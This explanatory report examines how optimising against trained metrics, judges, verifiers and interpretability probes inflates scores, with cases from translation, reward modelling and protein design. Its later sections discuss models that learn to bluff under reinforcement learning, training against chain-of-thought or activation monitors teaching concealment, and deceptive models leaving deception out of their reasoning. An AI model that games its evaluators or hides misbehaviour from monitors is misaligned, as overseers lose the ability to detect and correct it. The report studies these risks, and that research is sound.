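A good score on a trained metric doesn't show that quality rose, because training can produce it with or without better pictures. Before anyone trained on FID, a value near 1 was rare and usually belonged to a strong generator. Yang and colleagues can now produce generators with an FID of about 0.8 whose pictures people prefer to the original model's, but in early experiments they also repeatedly produced generators with an FID between 0.9 and 2.1 whose pictures were poor. The evidence that FD-loss improves pictures therefore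 comes from the 2,929 votes and the feature networks left out of training. The large generator's FID of 0.72 adds almost nothing to that evidence. Its CLIP ratio is 10.27, while the version trained on three networks has a lower ratio, 5.77, despite a slightly worse FID of 0.77.

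## Is it enough to evaluate with a different metric?

When developers trained image generators on FID, feature networks left out of training revealed flaws that FID had missed. Many developers therefore optimise one metric and report another. This works better when the two metrics share fewer mistakes. Machine translation offers some of the best evidence because researchers there have dozens of automatic metrics, use them both to improve and to grade systems, and regularly pay people to check the results.

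### Metric interference in machine translation

The oldest translation metrics are *lexical*, meaning they compare a translation's wording with that of a human translation. BLEU counts matching runs of words, and chrF counts matching runs of characters. *Neural* metrics, such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, are networks trained to predict the grades that people give to translations. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, does this without a human translation. Neural metrics usually agree with human graders better than lexical metrics do, so it is tempting to use them to build systems too.

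*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines *metric interference* as using the same or related metrics both to shape a system and to evaluate it. Interference is *direct* when the metric is used to select among the system's outputs at inference, and *indirect* when it influences the weights, for example by filtering the training data or supplying a reward.

To study the indirect kind, they selected 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by the highest score under CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. They trained the same small language model on each of the four selections and had it translate from English to Chinese. In the table, xCOMET and MetricX are the versions that need no human translation, and a lower MetricX score is better.

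| Training data selected by | chrF | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 24.36 | 59.71 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 62.73 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 59.05 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 61.87 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each filter gave the best result on its own metric, so a developer who filtered and evaluated with MetricX, for example, would conclude that it was the best filter. Filtering does seem to help, since nearly all the scores are better than with random data. CometKiwi gave the highest scores on both chrF and BLEURT, which were not used for filtering, and this is modest evidence in its favour. Pombal and colleagues conclude only that interference makes the best filter hard to identify.

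### Choosing among twenty translations

Direct interference had larger effects. A translation model produces a sentence word by word, and in *greedy decoding* it always takes the most probable next word. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* instead draws a set $C$ of different translations from the model at random and keeps the one that agrees best with the others:

$$\hat h=\arg\max_{h\in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{r\in C}u(h,r)$$

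Here $u(h,r)$ is a metric's score for translation $h$ when $r$ is used in place of the human translation. If the candidates fairly represent the possible good translations, the winner has the lowest expected loss, or risk. With 20 candidates, the program computes 400 scores. *Quality estimation* reranking, which is best-of-n selection with a metric like CometKiwi, needs only 20.

Pombal and colleagues drew 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, and selected among them with different metrics. These are the English–Chinese results, again with lower MetricX scores being better:

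| Translation selected by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy decoding) | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |

Selecting by COMET raised COMET from 87.22 to 88.38. According to a rule of thumb from earlier research, a gain of over one point means that people would prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75, and BLEURT fell slightly. A good paraphrase also has fewer characters in common with the reference, so the lower chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse. MetricX improved, but it is another neural metric, so it might share COMET's mistakes.

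To see how interference affects individual scores, the researchers needed an improvement that no metric had caused, so they compared the 7B model with its larger version, Tower-v2-70B, both using greedy decoding. chrF and COMET changed in the same direction for more than 70% of the sentences. When they compared the 7B model with and without selection by COMET, that share was about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost two points on average.

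They then looked at COMET scores after selection by BLEURT. These scores were also distorted, even though average COMET had dropped slightly, from 87.22 to 87.06. Meanwhile, chrF had dropped by more than four points, and for a given change in chrF, COMET was again higher than in the comparison of the two model sizes. The distortion was similar in kind to that from selection by COMET, but weaker. COMET and BLEURT are both neural networks trained on similar data, and their scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75.

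Part of this distortion could come from chrF underrating paraphrases. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using human grades from a 2024 competition instead of chrF, and found that COMET was inflated relative to those too.

Language models used as judges gave similar results to the other neural metrics. In a Chinese–English test, selecting translations by the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 on a five-point scale. It also slightly raised the score from another judge, InstructScore, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting by InstructScore likewise raised both judges' scores and lowered COMET and chrF. A developer who optimised for either judge and reported the other would therefore have announced an improvement.

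### Correcting the distorted score

Pombal and colleagues also propose a remedy, MintAdjust, which estimates the COMET score a translation would have had without interference. They train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict COMET from several other metrics, using translations that no metric helped to select. Its predictions then replace the COMET scores. The method needs no human grades. The other metrics are somewhat distorted too, but the researchers hope that combining them dilutes the bias of each.

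MintAdjust was tested on the 2024 competition, which covered 11 language pairs. One entry had used COMET to select its translations and came first in all 11 according to automatic metrics, but not according to people. The test scored how closely each metric matched people in ranking this entry against its rivals, where 1 means the same ranking with the same statistical confidence. COMET scored 0.8277 and MintAdjust 0.8278. The gap was larger against the strongest rivals, with 0.6775 for COMET and 0.6846 for MintAdjust, but that result comes from only about 32 pairs of systems.

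Other versions of MintAdjust did better, with the best reaching 0.8656. That score is probably a little too high, because it is the highest of 18 versions compared on the same human grades. A plain average of the same input metrics reached 0.8457, which suggests that much of the benefit came from choosing good metrics to combine.

Switching to a different metric didn't help. CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scored between 0.8199 and 0.8219, slightly below COMET, even though COMET had been used to select the translations. chrF, the metric least similar to COMET, scored only 0.5958, which shows that a metric can be independent of the one used for selection and still measure translation quality poorly.

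### What human graders found

Google researchers had already tested the rule directly with people in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, November 2024). They drew 128 candidate translations per source text from the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with many different metrics. As expected, each metric's average score was highest for the translations selected with it. Neural metrics also gave high scores to translations selected with other neural metrics. Selecting by MetricX, for example, raised the average xCOMET score from 82.3 to 85.5 over 14 language pairs, while chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3.

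For six of the language pairs, human raters checked the translations using professional-style error marking. Each rater marked and weighted the errors in every version of a passage, with 400 passages per pair. Translations selected by a single metric were generally no better than greedy ones. In four cases they were significantly worse, although they scored significantly better on other neural metrics. One of these cases was Chinese–English translations selected by MetricX.

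The researchers give an example from an exchange about an online purchase, in which a Chinese sentence means "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." Selecting with MetricX and selecting with xCOMET produced the same fluent translation, which wrongly states that the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The human rater gave this translation 11 penalty points and the greedy version 1, but both metrics scored it as better than the greedy version. A developer who selected with one metric and checked with the other would therefore have missed the mistake. CometKiwi and an older version of COMET scored it lower than the greedy version, although they belong to the same family as xCOMET, so a metric's family is only a rough guide to which mistakes it shares with other metrics.

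Selecting by several metrics together worked better. One method ranks all 128 candidates by each metric and keeps the one with the best average rank. With a mix of neural and lexical metrics, it produced significantly better translations than greedy decoding and had the best overall result of all the methods tested. Each passage had only one rater, so there is no way to check how consistent the grades were, but the same person graded all versions of a passage, which makes the comparison fairer.

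Earlier studies had found that selecting translations by a single metric improved their quality as judged by human raters. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, and that modern language models are already fluent. In their own study, single-metric selection tended to improve fluency in widely spoken languages but increased errors of meaning for most language pairs. Minimum Bayes risk decoding may add to the problem, because metrics like MetricX then compare candidates only with each other, not with the source text, so a fluent mistake that appears in many candidates will score well.

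In August 2025, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, which ranked that year's entries to WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. They used three trained metrics and two language-model judges, and warned that the ranking might favour systems that rerank their outputs. They had included the judges partly to reduce this bias, but some contestants had used the same judging method as a reward model.

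For English to Egyptian Arabic, the first-place system scored 0.388 on xCOMET, far above the 0.267 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came eighth. The judge based on GPT-4.1 reversed the order, giving the first-place system 75.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.5. We can't tell from these scores alone which system translates better.

Where human grades exist, they replace the automatic ranking. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators evaluated the systems, but the organisers could include only about 18 per language pair and chose them by automatic score. A contestant who had not optimised for the metrics could therefore miss the human evaluation, which made their automatic rank final.

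### How much of the second metric's gain is real?

A simple model explains why a different metric removes only part of the problem. Suppose each candidate translation has a true quality $Q$, and two metrics score it as

$$M_1=Q+S+E_1,\qquad M_2=Q+S+E_2$$

$S$ is an error that both metrics make, such as overrating fluent sentences, while $E_1$ and $E_2$ are errors that only the first and only the second metric make, respectively. Suppose $Q$, $S$, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are independent and normally distributed across candidates, with variances 1, 1, 2 and 2. Each metric then has variance 4 and standard deviation 2.

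A program keeps whichever of 20 candidates has the highest $M_1$. The highest of 20 independent normal values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so $M_1$ rises by $1.87\times2$, or 3.73 before rounding. Any other quantity $Y$ rises in proportion to its covariance with $M_1$:

$$\text{expected rise in }Y = 1.87\times\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,M_1)}{\text{standard deviation of }M_1}$$

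The covariance of $M_1$ with true quality is 1, the variance of $Q$. Its covariance with $M_2$ is 2, because both metrics contain $Q$ and $S$. True quality therefore rises by 0.93 and $M_2$ by 1.87. Reporting $M_2$ removes the part of the gain that came from the private error $E_1$, but the reported gain is still twice the real improvement. A metric that shared no error with $M_1$ would rise by 0.93 on average, the same as true quality.

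In this model, the real share of the second metric's gain is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(S)}$$

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula, so drawing fewer candidates reduces the exaggeration in absolute terms but not in proportion. The real share does depend on how much the candidates differ in quality. If a better translation model lowers the variance in candidate quality to 0.25 and the errors stay the same, the real share falls from 50% to 20%. This fits the suggestion by Kovacs and colleagues that selection has become less useful as translation models have improved.

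Averaging metrics before selecting reduces their private errors. With four metrics of this kind, true quality rises by 1.18 instead of 0.93. If the four have the same total error as before but share none of it, quality rises by 1.41. Kovacs and colleagues found a small benefit when they averaged three metrics from the COMET family. For Chinese–English, the average had a rank correlation of 0.35 with human grades, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the three separately.

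The model compares the selected translation with an average candidate, but the studies compare it with a greedy translation, which may well be better than the average candidate. Suppose it is better by 1.0 in true quality. Then the translation selected by one metric is 0.07 worse than the greedy one, while the second metric shows an improvement of 0.87. Selecting by four metrics gives a real gain of 0.18 or 0.41, depending on whether the metrics share errors. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the main pattern in the Google study, where related metrics showed gains that people didn't see and only the ensemble produced a real improvement.

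Developers need human grades to estimate the real share. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the metrics' correlations with true quality and $\rho_{12}$ is their correlation with each other, the real share in this model equals $\rho_1\rho_2/\rho_{12}$. For COMET and BLEURT, $\rho_{12}$ is 0.75. If each had a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, about 48% of a gain on the unused metric would be real, compared with about 85% if each had a correlation of 0.8. A high correlation between two metrics may therefore come from recognizing good translations or from making the same mistakes.

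The model's assumption of normally distributed errors is optimistic. If very large errors are frequent, the selected output can be worse than an average one, as in the worst cases of Goodhart's law.

### One judge for training and another for testing

Developers of language models face the same problem when one model scores answers during reinforcement learning and another evaluates the result. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job, since both estimate how good people would find a piece of generated text. They differ mainly in how they are used. A metric usually measures one well-defined quality, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, while a reward model has to score many kinds of answers according to one company's policies.

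Researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other, and Gehrmann thinks this leads them to repeat each other's mistakes. For example, one test of reward models on translations did not include a translation metric. When Gehrmann added CometKiwi, then three years old and tiny by current standards, it identified the better of two English–Chinese translations in 86% of difficult cases, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. Gehrmann recommends that the fields share methods but keep their tools separate, partly because of Goodhart's law and partly because relying on a few common benchmarks would encourage everyone to optimise for the same flaws.

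Even judges from different companies can make many of the same errors. Gehrmann had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 decide whether articles supported their summaries. The two models agreed in 89% of cases, whereas human raters agree with each other in 73%. The language models in the experiment matched the human label about 70 to 74% of the time. If both judges were right 72% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree in only about 60% of cases. At 89% agreement, when one is wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer about 80% of the time.

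That figure probably overstates the shared error. Human raters often disagree on this task, so some of the labels must be wrong, and two judges that answered those cases correctly would both be marked wrong. Even so, adding GPT-5's verdict to Gemini's would help less than one might hope.

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge scores separately. Adding up the scores can reward an answer for using evidence well even when the evidence is false. Their method, GEAR, reduces the credit for a criterion when another criterion it depends on has not been met. They first used two judges from the same model family. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B judged answers during training, and the larger Qwen3-32B judged the finished models.

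With Qwen3-32B as judge, GEAR beat simple addition by an average of 6.75 points over three benchmarks and two trained models. Because this judge is closely related to the Qwen judge used in training, Lv and colleagues also evaluated the models with each benchmark's own method, using GPT-4.1 for medical answers, Gemini for legal ones and a specialised critic for writing. The average gain was 6.0 points. They also replaced all the Qwen models involved in scoring, including the training judge, and found a gain of 5.9 points.

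The original result held up well partly because both the GEAR models and the ones trained with simple addition had trained on Qwen3-8B's verdicts, so any tendency to please Qwen judges would raise both scores and largely cancel out. It would not cancel out in a comparison with an untrained model. In a blind test on 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties (95% interval 66.7 to 78.3). However, they judged how well the answers met the rubric and were not experts checking medical or legal facts.

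At the investment company Vanguard, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used judges from different families from the start. They trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system finds better documents. The reward combined a retrieval score with a judge's score on a rubric distilled from experts' opinions:

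$$R=a\,R_{\text{retrieval}}+(1-a)\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

To check whether the model had only learned to score well with this judge, the researchers gave the documents it found to another language model, which wrote an answer. Two other judges then graded the answer without seeing the rubric. When the answer was based on the top three documents, adding the rubric to the reward raised the average grade from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both judges gave higher grades, though the gain was small.

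Bansal and colleagues take a "disagreement rate" of about 12% as a sign that these judges score independently. The number is the average standard deviation of the two grades for each answer, and most of it comes from one judge consistently grading higher than the other. The judges' average grades were 0.64 and 0.85, and that gap alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.106, out of the 0.12 reported. Two judges with identical opinions could produce nearly the same figure if one graded more generously.

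The retrieval results are stronger evidence because they depend on known answers instead of a judge's opinion. The system found a document containing the answer among its top three for 71.9% of the 9,000 test questions when the reward left out the rubric, and for up to 74.0% when the reward included it. Both rewards also included a retrieval score, so the metric is not independent of training. But adding the rubric reduced the weight on retrieval, so the higher score is unlikely to come from optimising that metric harder.

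### Computer models that check designed proteins

In biology, an experiment can eventually show whether a computational prediction was right. Researchers use generative models to design *binders*, proteins that attach to a target such as a receptor on a cell. Making and testing each design in a laboratory is expensive, so they first run the designs through a structure predictor, a network that computes how the protein would fold and fit the target. A design counts as a success on the computer if the predictor's confidence is high enough. A predictor used this way is called a *verifier*.

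*ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares such verifiers on an older collection of nearly 480,000 designs for nine targets, of which laboratory tests had confirmed 1,385 as binders. None of these designs had passed through a modern structure predictor before the tests, which makes the collection unusually good for checking the verifiers. For each verifier and target, the study selected the 1% of designs with the highest scores on one standard measure of confidence.

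The verifiers found largely different sets of true binders, and few binders ranked in the top 1% for several verifiers at once. For several targets, combining all the selections recovered many more binders than any single selection did. This suggests that the verifiers make large errors that they don't share, which is when combining them or adding an outside check helps most. It also means that a success rate reported with one verifier can differ considerably from the rate with another.

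Another test used designs that a verifier had already selected. Liu and colleagues examined 571 designs from the generative model RFdiffusion, all with known laboratory results. RFdiffusion's developers had filtered these designs with AF2-IG, a verifier based on AlphaFold 2. The table gives the share of true binders among all the designs, among those that pass AF2-IG's standard thresholds and among those that pass Protenix-Mini, a newer verifier modelled on AlphaFold 3.

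| Target | All designs | Pass AF2-IG | Pass Protenix-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mdm2 | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| IL-7Rα | 34% | 32% | 41% |
| Insulin receptor | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| Influenza HA | 17% | 13% | 0% |
| PD-L1 | 13% | 13% | 39% |
| TrkA | 6% | 7% | 0% |
| All six | 24% | 25% | 48% |

Passing AF2-IG gave almost no information about whether a design would bind, because the designs tested in the laboratory had already been selected for scoring well on it. Protenix-Mini still separated good designs from bad ones for some targets. Its overall figure of 48% overstates how well it did, since 53 of the 121 designs it passed were for Mdm2, where most designs worked. It also missed every binder for two targets. But for PD-L1, filtering with it tripled the share of binders, to 7 of the 18 designs that passed.

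Selection of this kind does not change the designs, whereas *hallucination-based* methods repeatedly alter a design to raise a structure predictor's confidence. This makes it easier to find sequences that score well but have no biological meaning. Liu and colleagues warn that verifiers from a similar family may then give overly optimistic success rates, even if they are "nominally different checkpoints". The researchers have not yet measured the size of this effect.

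Their own comparison shows why it would be useful to know. They scored several design methods with AF2-IG, using thresholds proposed by the developers of BindCraft, a hallucination-based method. For the receptor EGFR, 9.9% of BindCraft's sequences passed, compared with at most 0.2% for each of five methods that generate designs without this kind of search. BindCraft may be much better at designing EGFR binders, or better at satisfying this type of verifier. The pass rates fit both explanations, and only laboratory tests of the designs could distinguish between them.

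### Which evaluator shares the fewest errors?

The evidence supports a rough ranking of evaluators, from most to least likely to share errors with the signal used in training or selection.

| Evaluator | Errors it probably shares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same metric | All of them | AF2-IG on designs that AF2-IG had selected |
| A metric or model of the same family | Those caused by similar data and design | Qwen3-32B after training with Qwen3-8B |
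| One of a different family | Those caused by common training data or habits | xCOMET on the translation that MetricX had selected |
| People | Those that metrics have learned from human ratings | Blind preferences between pairs of answers |
| A physical experiment | Very few | Laboratory tests of binding |

Human raters are not completely independent of the metrics, because most neural metrics and reward models learn from human ratings. If raters tend to favour confident answers, a reward model will learn the same preference, and a language model trained on that reward will score well with both the raters and the reward model. Gehrmann cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning can make a model's errors harder for people to detect. Expert graders with time to check facts are a better safeguard than quick preference ratings. An experiment avoids this problem but may test only a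 narrow question, since a protein that binds its target in a laboratory may still fail as a medicine.

The order describes only shared errors, but a good evaluator must also be accurate. chrF has little in common with COMET, but it was much worse at ranking translation systems. A probe held back for auditing a model's internals must meet the same two requirements. It may have the same blind spots as a probe used in training if developers trained both on the same examples, and its independence is of little use if it is a poor detector.

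Developers also don't need people to grade every output. A few hundred are enough to estimate how much of an automatic metric's gain is real, provided they include outputs from the optimised system. Grades for ordinary outputs can't show whether optimisation has found mistakes that were rare before. The 250 pairs in the study by Lv and colleagues gave a margin of error of about six percentage points, which was easily narrow enough to confirm a preference of 73% but would be too wide to confirm many of the small improvements papers report.

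## Should readings of a model's internals and reasoning be kept out of training?

The evaluators described so far mostly judge what a model produces, such as pictures, translations or answers. Researchers can also examine how a language model arrives at an answer. They can read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before the answer, or apply a *probe* to its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute along the way. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes an activation $h$, a list of several thousand numbers, and computes

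$$z(h)=w\cdot h+b$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labelled examples, so that $z$ is positive when a property such as dishonesty is present. Some researchers want developers to keep all such readings out of training and use them only to test whether a model is aligned.

### What outputs leave out

Activations can contain information that is missing from the answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies models that learned during reinforcement learning to bluff on problems they can't solve from the information given. A probe fitted on the original model still ranked solvable problems above unsolvable ones in ten such models, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. But its average score was now positive for both kinds of problem, so the original cut-off, which treated a positive score as "solvable", would no longer have separated them.

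Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, found a similar gap between what a model's activations contain and what it writes. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B propose up to 256 fixes for each of its factual errors. Choosing among these fixes with probes on the model's activations corrected the error nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by grades the model wrote itself.

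*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that many dangerous plans would require long step-by-step reasoning, and that current models can do little of this without writing it down. The chain of thought is therefore useful for spotting such plans. People can also read it directly, whereas they need a tool to interpret activations.

Readings of a model's internals and of its reasoning both have limits. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes earlier probes that were meant to detect malicious requests but had learned to respond to trigger words and instructional phrasing. Simple word-count classifiers did just as well, so such probes reveal nothing beyond what is in the text. Both the probes and the classifiers failed on new kinds of data.

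Proponents of the test-set idea hope that internal readings can distinguish an honest model from one that behaves honestly only while developers are watching, even if the two give identical answers in every test. Developers already train heavily on outputs, so internal readings are among the few measures of alignment they have not trained on.

### The case for a ban

The best-known statement of the strict position is by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025). It calls a model's output X, the method by which the model arrives at it M, and the technique for analysing that method T. The rule is "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." The argument for it has five steps:

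1. Developers need T because it can reveal misbehaviour that X doesn't.
2. If T supplies a training signal, training favours any change that improves the reading, including changes that only make misbehaviour harder to read.
3. Behaving better is usually the easier change to find, so early results look good. With more training, the other kind of change becomes more likely.
4. T therefore fails for exactly the misbehaviour that developers most need it to detect.
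5. Indirect use has the same effect more slowly. If developers use a reading in any way that affects this model or a later one, they apply some of the same pressure.

Training against a monitor can teach a model to avoid detection without dropping the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes a model's thoughts more aligned and partly makes the unaligned ones harder to detect.

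The second step is Goodhart's law, which is hard to dispute. The third is an empirical claim about how training proceeds, and it could be true of only some methods. No developer could follow the fifth to the letter. A company that cancels a release because of a bad reading, and then trains a successor with that failure in mind, has let T affect a model. Mowshowitz admits that avoiding all such pressure is extremely hard, and elsewhere treats it as something to use sparingly.

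That second reading is easier to defend. It also fits the theory of adaptive reuse, because a single pass-or-fail verdict on a finished model reveals far less than a probe score used in thousands of weight updates.

Commercial incentives work against the ban, especially for chains of thought. Users like to see a model's reasoning, but a company that displays it has a reason to train it to be presentable. Long reasoning also costs money, so companies want to shorten it. Mowshowitz suggests leaving the reasoning untrained and using a separate check to determine whether users see all of it or only a summary. The post also quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who warns that leaving the chain of thought untrained is not a complete solution, because a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of the written reasoning.

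Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, considers the argument entirely correct for the obvious ways of training language models, but sees a possible exception in the human brain. People feel good when they believe that a distant friend is happy, so some part of the brain must be turning beliefs into reward. On Byrnes's account, that reward changes what people want while evidence continues to shape their beliefs, so the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs it depends on. Byrnes later added that the reward could still reinforce a bad plan that happened to get a good reading. Language models have no known division of this kind between beliefs and desires.

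### Are internals special?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against the ban in February 2026. In passages quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Nanda points out that all training optimises some proxy for the behaviour developers want. Ratings of outputs are one such proxy, and few people object to training on them. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to keep internals out of training, and thinks the decision depends on facts that nobody has yet established. Internals might also help developers specify goals that are hard to define through outputs, such as doing the right thing for the right reason.

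The chest drains from the start of this report provide an example. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with the condition had a drain and no other patient did, so the classifier could not learn from the labels to look for the disease instead of the drain. They divided the test patients into four groups by whether each had a collapsed lung and whether each had a drain. In the worst group, the classifier was right 33.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data.

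The researchers then found the direction in the activations that corresponds to a drain, and penalized diagnoses that depended on it. This closed most of the gap. Each group had only 25 test patients, so the standard error is about ten points and small differences between methods mean little. But the improvement was measured against true diagnoses, which the penalty didn't use. The network that computed the activations also stayed fixed, so training couldn't alter the reading.

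*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also quotes Bronson Schoen's comment on Nanda's post. Schoen replies that the important thing is to have a held-out detector. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning that led to it, and then the activations behind that reasoning. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing further back to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it damages monitoring, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

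Nanda answers that interpretability is a large collection of tools. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear ones may still work, as may *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Probes for other concepts may also be unaffected. Nanda adds that, apart from probes that detect misuse, researchers have yet to show that reading internals does anything important. This weakens the case for keeping these tools out of training, since a ban gives up a possible training method to preserve a test of unproven value. It also weakens the case for training on them, because tools that detect problems poorly would provide a poor training signal.

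### Which readings to train on

Developers can train on some internals and still have the held-out detector that Schoen wants if they divide their proxies between training and evaluation, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends. This works only if the held-out detector doesn't fail in the same cases as the proxies used in training. The post suggests several ways to decide which proxies to train on and which to hold out.

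One approach is to consider whether a reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the answer. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose study the post quotes, predict that conflicting rewards make reasoning less useful for monitoring, unrelated rewards have no effect, and rewards that agree make it more useful. Their experiments confirmed the prediction about conflicting rewards. For example, penalising any mention of cheating conflicts with the reward for the answer if cheating earns points. Rewarding a model for clear prose is probably unrelated to whether its code passes a test.

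The post favours responding to a bad reading with targeted corrections rather than a plain penalty. For example, developers could have a language model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, derive a principle from the description, and train on that principle. The post also presents training as a more acceptable fix for sloppy work and cheating on tests than for scheming against humans, and says developers should probably not release a model that schemes.

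These are reasoned guesses, and the author calls them that. Several research groups have trained on internals and measured the results.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company whose research programme is to guide training with interpretability. They wanted Gemma to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Checking each claim with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a web search would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps. Probes that had learned to imitate Gemini's verdicts cost about $3,800. The procedure works as follows:

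1. One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates the chance that each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the program asks Gemma in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the response. A probe on this copy's activations scores how well the response deals with the error.
4. The program multiplies this score by the frozen model's written ratings of legibility and relevance. Reinforcement learning adjusts Gemma to raise the result.

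The probes keep running when people use the system. Gemma writes 32 responses for each suspicious claim. A majority vote decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and the probes pick the best response of that kind. The program inserts that response into the answer before Gemma continues writing.

On 999 test prompts, this reduced hallucinations by 58%. The retrained model alone accounted for only 10 of those points. Another 35 came from having corrections in the text while Gemma wrote the rest, and 13 from the corrections themselves. When the corrections stayed outside the running text, the trained model reduced hallucinations by 31%. The original model did about as well with probes and inserted corrections but no training. The 58% is therefore a result for the whole system, including the evaluator.

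Three feedback routes remain. The probe scores change the weights through the reward, they select outputs at inference, and Gemini both labelled the examples for the probes and counted the hallucinations at the end. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes will have learned to accept it, training will have encouraged it, and the final count will miss it. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that "most labels are internally consistent by construction" and checked many by hand. A trivial explanation, such as the model making fewer claims, is unlikely, because the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6) and did about equally well on standard benchmarks.

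Running the probes on a frozen copy of the model blocks the most direct way for training to fool them. Goodfire explains in its account of *Features as Rewards* that gradients can't flow through the probes to the model in training, so the model can raise its score only by writing different text. This nearly meets Byrnes's condition that the reward shouldn't change what it reads. It also makes the probe more like an ordinary reward model, since both take in text and return a score. It is debatable under the strict position's definitions whether this counts as training on T or as training on X with an unusual judge. The main remaining risk is that true quality will rise and then fall as the model is optimized against the score, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found with reward models.

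The reward probes still worked after training. In one run, Goodfire used them to pick the best of 32 responses, and the success rates were essentially the same whether it ran them on the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. Goodfire presents this as encouraging for the test-set idea but "only a first data point", which seems right.

A probe that still works after training is stronger evidence if the training changed the model substantially. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes fitted on a base model keep working on models distilled from it. It leaves out models trained only by reinforcement learning because the available ones had activations almost identical to the base model's, with a similarity of at least 0.9998, so they couldn't test whether a probe survives change. Goodfire's training may also have changed its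 model too little to be a hard test. Prasad and colleagues themselves say that more optimisation might change the result.

### Fine-tuning against toxicity probes

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) kept some probes out of training. They asked Gemma 3 1B, a small model without alignment training, to reply to toxic online comments, and an existing text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or non-toxic. They then fitted logistic-regression probes on the model's average activation at layer 20, each on its own set of 500 replies. They used some of these probes in training, held out two, and fitted two more on the finished model.

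The experiments used the probes in two ways. In *preference training*, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and training made the reply with the best probe score more likely relative to the one with the worst. In *penalty training*, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with an added penalty for activations that a probe scored as toxic. The last three columns give AUCs.

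| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from the text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation without a penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
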